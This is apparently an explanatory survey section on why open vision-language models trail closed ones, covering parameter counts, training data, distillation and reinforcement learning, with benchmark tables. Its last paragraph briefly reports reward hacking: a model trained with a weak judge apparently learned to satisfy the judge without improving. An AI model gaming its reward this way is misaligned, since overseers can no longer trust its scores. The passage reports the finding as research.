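A model can have two sizes. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token it reads or writes. Developers of very large models often choose a mixture of experts instead, in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the model has E experts of n parameters each, uses k of them at a time and has s parameters that it always uses, then

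$$N_{\text{total}} = s + E\,n, \qquad N_{\text{active}} = s + k\,n$$

If s is 2 billion and the model uses 4 of its 64 experts for each token, with 0.5 billion parameters per expert, it has 34 billion parameters in total and 4 billion active. The total determines how much memory the model needs and limits how much information it can store. The active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. Model names often include both numbers. For example, Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, according to *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

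The distinction may explain some surprising results on *OMIBench*.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 8 | 26.6 |
| | 30 | 3 | 28.6 |
| | 32 | 32 | 35.8 |
| | 235 | 22 | 34.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 | 8 | 26.3 |
| | 30 | 3 | 20.4 |
| | 38 | 38 | 27.3 |
| | 241 | 28 | 26.3 |

InternVL3.5 with 241 billion parameters did no better than the version with 8 billion, so a larger model doesn't always score higher, even within a family. *OMIBench* argues that scores instead rise almost linearly with the number of active parameters. This fits Qwen3-VL's two largest versions, although the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. It doesn't fit the smaller versions, where the one with 3 billion active parameters beat the one with 8 billion. It also doesn't explain the InternVL3.5 result, because the larger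 version has 28 billion active parameters and the smaller has 8 billion.

Chen and colleagues also cite GPT-4o as evidence that scale is not enough, but its size is undisclosed, so its score cannot show how size affects performance. They describe it as slightly ahead of the open models, but in their results it scored 24.9, about 11 points below the best Qwen3-VL model.

The open models in the table are the Instruct versions. The Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, generally scored about 10 points higher at the same size. A similar gain would cut Gemini 3 Pro's 15-point lead to roughly 5.

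On MMGist, total parameters seem to matter more than active ones, at least for Gemma 4. The version with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, scored 45.6, much closer to the dense 31-billion model (49.3) than to the small E4B (29.1). InternVL3.5's results are more mixed. The version with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, came within about two points of the dense 38-billion version on expert knowledge (32.8 against 34.9), but did no better than the 8-billion version on visual logic (14.1 against 13.9). This may be because knowledge depends on how much a model can store and logic on how much it can calculate, but the 26-billion Gemma 4 did well on both.

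Models with more active parameters seem to read documents better. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.601, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with only 3 billion active parameters, scored 0.463. The older Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored 0.382 even though it has far more total and active parameters than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the model's generation mattered as well.

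### Very large open models

The strongest sign that size helps open models comes from the primary-school puzzles of Huti and colleagues. Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, solved 60 percent of them, while the next best open models solved about 45 percent and trailed Gemini 3.0 Flash by 33 points. If size caused all of Kimi-K2.5's lead over those models, it would account for 15 of the 33 points. But Kimi-K2.5 also differs from them in developer, data and training, so 15 points is a generous estimate.

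Kimi-K2.5's accuracy was also uneven, differing by nearly 35 points between its best and worst types of puzzle, compared with 10 to 25 points for many of the other leading models. Huti and colleagues add that few schools could run the hardware a model this large needs, and that this removes much of the benefit of open weights.

In later results, large open models trail the best closed model by anywhere from about 1 point on one test to 23 on another.

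DeepSeek has also released an open vision-language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, under the MIT license. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek-V4多模态模型开源* (2026), a Chinese news report from 31 August, says the company added a vision module to the design of its language model V4-Flash and continued training. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the new model ranked first on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It also did better than V4-Flash on five of seven text-only tasks and worse on one.

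This suggests that a strong open language model can become a strong vision-language model without losing much of its ability with text. The ZeroBench score is a lenient one, however, because it gives credit if any of five attempts is right. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each independent attempt, it gets credit with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

A model that is right only one time in five would get credit 67 percent of the time, so DeepSeek's lead doesn't show that its model is more reliable than Claude Opus 4.8 on a single try.

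### How large would the closed models have to be?

The results for open families allow a rough check on whether size alone could explain a closed model's lead. Suppose a family gains b points each time its size doubles, and a closed model leads the family's largest version by G points. For size to explain the whole lead, the closed model would have to be larger by a factor of

$$2^{G/b}$$

On the scene-knowledge questions in *LENS*, Qwen2.5-VL gained 8.3 points between 3 and 72 billion parameters, or about 1.8 points per doubling. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the largest version by 4.5 points. At that rate, Qwen2.5-VL would need about 400 billion parameters to match Gemini. The same calculation for spatial relations gives about 130 billion. For InternVL3, it gives about 780 billion for scene knowledge and 1.3 trillion for spatial relations.

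Kimi-K2.5 has a trillion parameters, so a model of that size is feasible, and size alone could in principle explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on *LENS*. But the estimates differ by a factor of ten, and they assume that each doubling in size helps as much as the last. Yao and colleagues already saw diminishing returns on some tasks.

Size cannot explain most of the gap between InternVL3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMGist. The InternVL3.5 family gained about 2.2 points with each doubling in size, and its largest version trailed Gemini by 27 points. At that rate, Gemini would need about 150 trillion parameters for size alone to explain the gap, which is hardly credible.

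Prices are a poor substitute for published sizes. Huti and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Flash, at $0.50 per million input tokens, did better than models that cost ten times as much. Flash may be a small model that Google trained very well, or a larger one that it runs cheaply. If Flash is a mixture of experts, even its total parameter count would not show how much computation it uses per answer.

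## Do open models lack the right training data?

Open models do lack some useful training data, and supplying it has raised their scores by several points, mostly in mathematics. In January 2026, a public dataset of worked solutions narrowed the gap between an open model with 8 billion parameters and GPT-5 mini from 8.9 points to 1.5, averaged over 14 tests. The dataset helped much less on questions that need expert knowledge. It is harder to tell whether missing data causes the gap with closed models, because their owners do not disclose what they trained on.

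### What captions leave out

Vision-language models learn much of what they know about images from captions, and people who write captions skip whatever seems obvious. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium may mention the game but will rarely say how many people are in the picture or who is standing to the left of whom. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They estimated how often public training data contains four kinds of information: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after the moment shown.

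They searched for keywords such as "right of", then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because some matches, such as "right of way", don't describe a position. These are their estimates of the percentage of examples that really contain each kind.

| Training data | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
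| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion captioned images. The word "black" appears in 3.2 percent of its captions, more often than all four kinds of information combined.

Kamath and colleagues then wrote or adapted four tests. The first has 412 questions about whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. The second has 507 questions that require counting two to ten objects. The third has 800 questions that require picking the one attribute an object does not have, and the fourth has 200 questions about whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. People answer nearly all of these questions correctly.

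| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 92.0 | 87.8 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
| o1 (closed) | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Numbers appear almost three times as often in Molmo's training data as in LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo counts far better. Position fits this pattern less well, because Molmo scored higher with a smaller share of relevant text. However, Molmo was also trained on object coordinates, which a keyword search does not find, and these may explain its score.

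Closed models have the same weakness to some extent. GPT-4o did worse than chance at saying what is absent. The small open model Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 81 across the four tests, above GPT-4o (75) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (78). Only o1 scored higher, at 87. Reporting bias therefore better explains why models of this generation were bad at certain questions than why open models trailed closed ones. Alibaba has not published Qwen2-VL's training data, so it is unknown whether better captions account for its high scores.

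Kamath and colleagues tested whether more data of the same kind would help, using 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of the CLIP encoder, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images. Larger models and more data did not improve answers about position or time, and barely improved those about absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

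Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not overcome reporting bias. This conclusion is safer for encoders than for complete vision-language models, because OpenCLIP only matches images with captions and has no language backbone. When LLaVA-1.5's backbone grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its position score rose from 37.6 to 61.7 with the same training data. Its other three scores changed much less, and its absence score fell.

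Asking captioners for the missing information works better. Kamath and colleagues had them caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 2 percent of captions mentioned something absent and 2 percent mentioned time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, these figures rose to 52 and 44 percent.

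They also trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on two sets of about 26,000 examples each, one with 7 percent counting data and one with 39 percent. The model scored 50.7 on the counting test after training on the first set and 54.4 after the second. The sets were the same size, so the extra counting data probably caused the difference, but the higher score was still far below Molmo's 83.8.

### Answers without steps

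Instruction data can also leave out the reasoning. Suppose a dataset contains the museum chart, the question about the largest percentage increase, and the answer "A". Training on this example lowers the loss

$$L = -\log p(\text{A} \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

This loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the letter A. A model that calculates all three percentages can reach the same loss as one that always picks the earliest year, or one that has learned that A is often right. The example doesn't show that the rise must be divided by the previous year's attendance.

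If the dataset also contains a worked solution with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

The model must now also predict "100 percent", "75 percent" and "40 percent", each from the chart and the steps before it, so a shortcut to the answer letter is no longer enough for a low loss. In many public datasets of questions about images, every answer is a single word or number, which also encourages models to reply too briefly.

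### MMFineReason

In *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) added worked solutions to a large set of public questions. They collected 2.3 million questions with images from existing datasets and removed web links, damaged text and tasks such as drawing. Where a question told the model to answer directly, they rewrote it to ask for careful reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model, then wrote a solution to each question.

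The researchers kept a solution only if it passed three checks. It had to follow the required format and contain at least 100 words, which excluded about 1 percent. It could not repeat the same run of 50 words or symbols three times. Its final answer also had to match the one in the original dataset, and about 20 percent failed this check. The answer check removed many of the large model's mistakes, along with some questions whose answer keys were wrong.

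The resulting dataset has 1.8 million examples, with solutions totaling 5.1 billion tokens. Solutions average 2,910 tokens, compared with 1,063 in HoneyBee, an earlier public dataset. About 79 percent of the examples are mathematics, 14 percent science, 5 percent puzzles and games, and 2 percent general questions.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the data, then applied reinforcement learning. The first stage alone raised the models' average scores across 14 tests by 9.2, 9.7 and 7.4 points respectively. They also tried other data with the 8-billion-parameter model.

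| Further training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Examples | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.6 |
| HoneyBee | 2.5 million | 65.1 |
| MMR1 | 1.6 million | 67.4 |
| MMFineReason, hardest questions only | 123,000 | 73.3 |
| MMFineReason | 1.8 million | 75.0 |
| MMFineReason, then reinforcement learning | 1.8 million | 75.7 |

Every row starts from the same model, so size and backbone don't explain the differences between rows. More training is not enough by itself, since the two older datasets slightly lowered the average. Most of MMFineReason's questions come from MMR1, so the new solutions and the selection probably matter more than the questions.

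The hardest 123,000 questions, which Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking failed in all four attempts, make up 7 percent of the dataset but produced over three quarters of the gain. The model solved about two thirds of the questions in the dataset on every attempt, and training on those added little.

Two further experiments suggest that the improvement did not come from image handling. Adding a description of the image before each solution raised one logic score by 1.1 points but did not help in mathematics. Raising the image resolution from 768 to 2,048 pixels per side helped with photographs of everyday scenes but did little for diagrams.

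Lin and colleagues also trained models on individual parts of the collection. The 1.5 million MMR1 examples with new solutions produced a reasoning score of 73.6, while just 814 examples from WeMath2.0-SFT produced 71.0. Because 814 examples cannot contain much mathematics, they more likely taught the model to use knowledge it already had, as Lin and colleagues suggest. Breadth also seemed to help. Questions from 300 college subjects produced 72.9, while a larger set of game problems produced only 67.7, and two geometry-only sets did no better.

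The gains varied widely by test. Before reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on MathVerse and 14 on MathVision, but only 1.7 on MMMU, which needs college-level knowledge. After reinforcement learning, it beat GPT-5 mini on MathVerse, 81.5 to 78.8, but trailed it on MMMU, 71.3 to 79.0. The dataset includes material from two of the tests, AI2D and ScienceQA, but scores on them rose by less than a point before reinforcement learning, so familiarity with them cannot explain the higher average.

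The gain over the Instruct model overstates how much the new data improves on the best existing training for open models. Alibaba had already used its own unpublished data to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons at length and scored 72.5. GPT-5 mini scored 76.5 at high effort. MMFineReason's first stage closed 2.5 points of the 4-point gap between these two models.

### MMVistaReason

In October 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers tried to get similar results from fewer examples and a wider range of tasks. *MMVistaReason* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added questions about counting, positions and computer screens to the usual mathematics and science. The team discarded every question that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved in any of four attempts. They gave the rest to Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters in turn, and kept a solution from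 the first model that got the answer right. This produced 528,000 examples, less than a third as many as MMFineReason.

If a model found several correct solutions, the team chose the one that made the right answer most probable. For a solution r and an answer a, the score is

$$s(r) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, r, a_{<t})$$

where |a| is the answer's length in tokens. A solution that reaches the right letter by a lucky guess should score lower than one whose steps lead to it. The method improved results by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over choosing a correct solution at random.

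The finished 9-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same as GPT-5.1 across 15 tests. In the table, "everyday vision" covers six tests of abilities such as counting, judging spatial relations and using a computer screen. "Analysis" covers nine tests of science, mathematics, logic and charts.

| Model | What its developer has published | Everyday vision | Analysis | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
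| Gemini 3 Flash | Nothing (closed) | 85.1 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nothing (closed) | 83.0 | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Thinking | Weights | 83.7 | 68.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Instruct | Weights | 82.7 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | Weights | 79.8 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| MMFineReason-8B | Weights and reasoning data | 78.7 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| MMVistaReason-9B | Weights and reasoning data | 83.8 | 68.1 | 74.4 |

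The most informative comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B in Thinking mode. MMVistaReason started from the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 68.9, and matched the results of Alibaba's own training. At this size, unpublished reasoning data no longer seems to give Alibaba much advantage over researchers who publish theirs.

Lin and colleagues describe their work as an open-data recipe, but the resulting models are not fully open, because Alibaba has not published the data for the Qwen3.5 base models. Alibaba's models also wrote all the solutions in the public dataset, so the dataset draws indirectly on unpublished data.

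MMVistaReason-9B was again weak on expert questions. It scored 20.7 on Scientists' First Exam, a test of understanding scientific data, while GPT-5.1 scored 27.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.5. It nearly tied GPT-5.1 elsewhere, but GPT-5.1 was an older closed model, as OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then.

### Training on college subjects

If open models lack expert knowledge, training them on expert questions might help. For *BMMR*, Xi, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 110,000 college-level questions on 300 subjects, in English and Chinese, from books, exams and quizzes. They set aside 20,458 for testing and used 88,991, each with a worked solution, for training.

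Before training, the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 38.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.2 on a sample of the test, but OpenAI's o3 scored 38.1 and GPT-4o scored 25.1, so only some closed models were ahead.

Xi and colleagues then trained five open models. They report a 19 percent improvement for InternVL2.5-78B, which had scored 28.8. This is almost certainly a relative gain. They also report a 72 percent improvement for a small model on computing questions, where it had scored 11, and a rise of 72 points would have put it far above every other model. The new overall score for InternVL2.5-78B would then be about

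$$28.8 \times 1.19 \approx 34.3$$

That gain closes roughly a quarter of its 21-point gap with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of it may come from familiarity with the question style, because the training and test sets come from the same collection. When GPT-4o sorted 19,000 responses from various models by type of error, missing knowledge was the largest category. Although nearly 89,000 examples are a lot for instruction tuning, they are very few for teaching 300 subjects.

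### What a student can copy from a teacher

MMFineReason and MMVistaReason both rely on distillation, in which one model, the student, learns only from what another model, the teacher, writes. A method such as dividing a rise by the previous year's figure appears in thousands of the teacher's solutions, so the student gets plenty of practice with it. A fact about one rare mineral may appear once or never, which gives the student little or no chance to learn it.

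Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found this limit in text-only language models. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best trained model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models did no better than before, and sometimes worse, on tests of knowledge and programming. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often false.

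Narrow imitation worked much better. Training a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one test greatly improved its score on that test. Using a larger base model also improved performance broadly, while adding more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models.

Later results with images only partly agree. MMFineReason raised accuracy on difficult mathematics by 10 to 20 points, so it changed much more than style. Its student models were trained on long solutions with checked answers instead of ordinary chat, saw about 34 times as many tokens as the largest set used in 2023, and started from much stronger models. But most of the training examples and many of the tests were mathematics, so the success resembles the narrow imitation that already worked in 2023. The small gain on MMMU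 fits the earlier finding that imitation does little for broad knowledge.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In the MMVistaReason experiments, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 69.8 after training on the 49,000 hardest questions, which only the largest teacher could solve, and 70.8 after training on the full mixture. The 9-billion-parameter student did as well after training on 124,000 solutions by the 27-billion-parameter teacher as after training on all 528,000. The training sets differ in size and difficulty as well as in teacher, so the results do not isolate the teacher's effect.

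Distillation can also pass on errors. Kamath and colleagues found many wrong counts and positions in LLaVA-1.5's data, such as "left of" where the image shows "right of". GPT-4 wrote much of that data without seeing the images. Checking final answers, as in MMFineReason, catches some of these errors, but free-form descriptions have no final answer to check.

### Molmo's alternative

Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) argue in *Molmo and PixMo* that many strong open vision-language models are in effect distilled versions of closed ones, which leaves researchers without the knowledge to build such models from scratch. The team therefore collected new data, called PixMo, to train the Molmo models without copying closed ones.

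People asked to type long captions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and some may paste in a description from a chatbot. The Molmo team instead asked them to talk about each image for 60 to 90 seconds. The recordings proved that a person had described the image. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model that could not see the images turned the transcripts into captions. The resulting captions cover 712,000 images and average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

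Other annotators pointed at objects, which produced 2.3 million questions paired with the locations of their answers. Molmo can therefore count by pointing to each object in turn. For charts and documents, a language model wrote code to draw each image, then used the code to write questions and answers. PixMo avoids distillation from vision-language models but still contains a lot of text written by language models.

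Deitke and colleagues tested how much performance they lost by not using GPT-4o. They trained the same model separately on several sets of captions and averaged each version's scores on 11 tests.

| Captions used in the first stage | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 74.9 |
| 158,000 images captioned by GPT-4V and GPT-4o, from an older dataset | 74.9 |
| PixMo images, described by people | 76.9 |
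| The same PixMo images, captioned by GPT-4o | 77.5 |

GPT-4o's captions gave an advantage of only 0.6 points on the same images. The older dataset did not help, even though closed models had written its captions. The average was 76.3 with a similar number of PixMo images. The choice of images therefore seems to have mattered more than the source of the captions.

Molmo's results also show how data affects particular skills. The three open models below all use the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 as their backbone.

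| Test | Molmo-72B | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMo-Count | 85.2 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 91.2 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 87.9 |
| MathVista | 58.6 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| MMMU | 54.1 | 56.8 | 64.5 | 69.1 |

Molmo led GPT-4o by 26 points on a counting test built by Molmo's developers but by only 3 on one built by others, so some of the larger lead probably comes from training on similar questions. On MathVista and MMMU, Molmo trailed both other open models. Deitke and colleagues think this is because its training data included little advanced reasoning.

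Ai2 has continued this approach. Ai2 (2025) says it built nine new datasets for Molmo 2, covering skills such as describing videos in detail and tracking objects in them, and distilled none of them from proprietary models. According to *Molmo2*, the strongest open-weight video models either learn from closed models' outputs or do not disclose their data. 智东西 reports that Molmo 3 reuses Molmo 2's instruction data and adds examples of its new tasks, and that its strongest results are on those tasks.

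### Does missing data cause the gap?

Most of these experiments show that better data helps open models, but not that a lack of it put them behind. A larger backbone would also raise their scores. Only the companies that build closed models could test the cause directly, by training the same architecture on their own data and on public data. In *MMFineReason*, Lin and colleagues say that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 benefit from large private datasets. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

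Molmo-72B trailed GPT-4o by 15 points on MMMU, while Qwen2-VL-72B, which has the same backbone as Molmo-72B, trailed it by less than 5. About two thirds of Molmo's deficit must therefore come from something other than the backbone. The vision encoder is an unlikely explanation, because switching between three common encoders changed a smaller Molmo's average score by at most 0.3 points. Differences in data, or in how the developers used it, are more likely. This is good evidence that data can produce a ten-point gap between two open models, and companies with closed models could have gained an advantage in the same way.

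Missing worked solutions probably caused part of the gap in mathematics with diagrams, since supplying them removed most of GPT-5 mini's lead. The case is weaker for expert knowledge, where neither MMFineReason's 1.8 million examples nor BMMR's 89,000 brought open models level with the best closed ones. If data explains the closed models' lead in expert knowledge, the relevant data is probably the much larger body of text and images that models learn from before instruction tuning. A larger closed model could also have retained more from the same material, and public results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

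## Does training models to reason at length close the gap?

Training open models to reason at length has closed much of the gap on math problems with diagrams but has helped less with perception and expert knowledge. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write long reasoning traces before they answer, scored far above open models without such training. Developers of open models adopted similar methods, and by February 2026 an open reasoning model outscored GPT-5 on one test.

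### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model on its own attempts rather than on worked solutions from another model. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the better solutions more probable. The text-only model DeepSeek-R1 showed how well this can work, and Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended it to images in *VLM-R1*. They note that a simple rule can calculate the reward precisely when a task has one fixed answer.

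The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a group of G solutions earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the museum question and only one ends with the right letter. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433:

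$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in the right solution and lowers it for the tokens in the other three. If all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

To keep the changes small, GRPO limits how much each token can contribute. If s is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximizes the average of

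$$\min\big(s A_i,\; \text{clip}(s,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good solution earns no further credit once it is 20 percent more probable than before.

### What the reward misses in an image

The reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose the model reads the museum's 2021 bar as 22,000 visitors instead of 20,000. It calculates rises of 120, 59 and 40 percent, picks A and gets full credit, so training reinforces the misreading along with the arithmetic. If it reads the bar as 15,000 in all four attempts, all four answers are B, every advantage is zero and training doesn't correct the mistake.

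Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, looked for this problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training it on geometry problems with a reward for right answers. Perception errors caused 78 percent of the 50 wrong answers they examined on MathVista and 76 percent of 25 on MathVerse. They also compared the model's perception on 50 problems before and after training. It differed on only six, with four differences in one direction and two in the other. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

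$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{0} + \binom{6}{1} + \binom{6}{2}}{2^6} = \frac{44}{64} \approx 0.69$$

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the training did not significantly improve perception. But with six differences, p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all six are in the same direction, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of errors. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, they gave the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B similar training and sorted 200 of its errors by hand. They attributed 67 percent to mistakes in perception, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure.

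### How far reasoning models led in 2025

In *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) planted one error in each of 534 web pages, slides and posters and asked models to find it. One shopping page, for example, gives the brand as IKEA in one place and Lorell in others. When models answered in their own words, o1 scored 51.4, GPT-4o 33.1 and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 17.6.

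Long reasoning probably explains only part of o1's 34-point lead over the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o did not have o1's reasoning training, yet it led Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 15.5 points. In a multiple-choice version, with options that described parts of the page in words, GPT-4o came within 4.4 points of o1, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B remained 25 points behind GPT-4o. The open models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so size may account for much of their deficit. The test may also have favored o1, because o1 had proposed the planted errors. Prompting models to reason step by step was no substitute for reasoning training, since it helped little and sometimes lowered scores.

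*RBench-V* (Guo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly where long reasoning helps. It contains 803 questions that people usually solve by drawing, for example by adding a line to a geometric figure or tracing a path through a maze. Overall, o3 scored 25.8, the best open model 10.6 and humans 82.3.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics, counting and games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 15.3 | 9.2 |
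| GPT-4o (closed) | 24.4 | 11.2 |
| o1 (closed, reasons at length) | 34.7 | 11.0 |
| o3 (closed, reasons at length) | 48.3 | 19.5 |
| Humans | 84.7 | 81.7 |

In mathematics, o1 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, but it did no better in other areas. Guo and colleagues observe that models often turn a geometry problem into algebra and solve it in text, which is harder to do with a maze. The newer o3 did improve outside mathematics, but it may differ from o1 in more than its reasoning. The comparison included no open model trained to reason at length, so it could not show how much of the gap such training would close.

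### Giving open models the same training

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. They wanted the open model DeepSeek-R1 to write long reasoning traces about images, but it reads only text. So they had a vision-language model describe each image in detail, gave the description to DeepSeek-R1, and kept its solution if the answer was right. They used the resulting 200,000 examples for supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems.

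The finished model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 49.9 to 55.6. On MathVista it scored 73.5, close to o1's 73.9. Versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters gained 11.0 and 8.9 points, but their second stage also used more data.

Huang and colleagues tested the stages separately, using three of the four tests. The lengths are averages on the training problems.

| Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Length of output (tokens) | Average of three tests |
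|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,285 | 50.7 |
| Traces only | 3,566 | 44.5 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning with a 16,000-token limit | 3,107 | 47.7 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning with limits of 4,000 and later 8,000 tokens | 2,057 | 55.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone added about one point, and the longest outputs coincided with the lowest score. After learning from the traces, the model reasoned at great length, but its correct solutions were mostly among the shorter ones. A tight length limit at the start of reinforcement learning pushed it toward shorter solutions. Sampling more solutions with the 16,000-token limit did not help, so the limit itself probably made the difference.

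The steps in the traces also mattered. When the researchers trained the model on the same examples with only the final answers, then applied reinforcement learning with tight limits, the average fell to 39.8. Skipping the supervised stage gave an average of 51.8.

Gou and colleagues argue that a weak language backbone limits what reinforcement learning can add. In their comparison, MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker, two open 7-billion-parameter models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged 43.9 and 44.5 on seven tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.0 alone and 53.2 with an outside reasoner. But ReVisual-R1, another 7-billion-parameter model, reached 49.2 after training on written-out reasoning, which suggests that good examples of reasoning can overcome part of the limit without a new backbone.

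### Rewarding perception as well as answers

Researchers have tried two main ways to make reinforcement learning improve perception. One is to reward a model for stating what the image shows. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve geometry problems and kept 1,442 that it got right. A language model then extracted the facts Gemini had read from each figure, such as the length of a side. In a manual check, 96 percent of these facts were accurate. During training, another language model judged which facts appeared in each solution. If o_j is 1 when fact j appears and 0 when it doesn't, the extra reward for a problem with m facts is

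$$r_{\text{perception}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

In the museum example, a solution that reads three of the four bars correctly would earn 0.75, even if its final answer were wrong. The model began to repeat itself under this reward, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

The table compares the result with ordinary GRPO on the same base model.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With GRPO | With perception reward | o1 |
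|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.1 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| MathVerse | 47.4 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| MathVision | 25.1 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 60.3 |
| MMMU | 55.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.0 | 38.2 | 42.4 | 62.4 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.4 points across eight tests. Removing only the perception reward lowered the score by 1.4 points, so the repetition penalty probably supplied some of the gain. A repeat of the before-and-after comparison on 50 problems found ten differences in one direction and two in the other (p = 0.04). Supervised training on Gemini's solutions to the same problems lowered most scores, so the improvement did not come simply from exposure to a closed model's work.

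This training, on 1,442 geometry problems, removed nearly three quarters of the gap with o1 on MathVerse but only a tenth of it on MathVision, which consists of harder contest problems. So few problems are not enough to show whether training can close the MathVision gap. Training on MMFineReason's 1.8 million worked solutions raised a newer open model's MathVision score by 14 points.

The method also depends on a capable judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly, but the trained model scored below the original on MathVerse and MathVision. It had probably learned to satisfy the judge without getting better at reading the figures.

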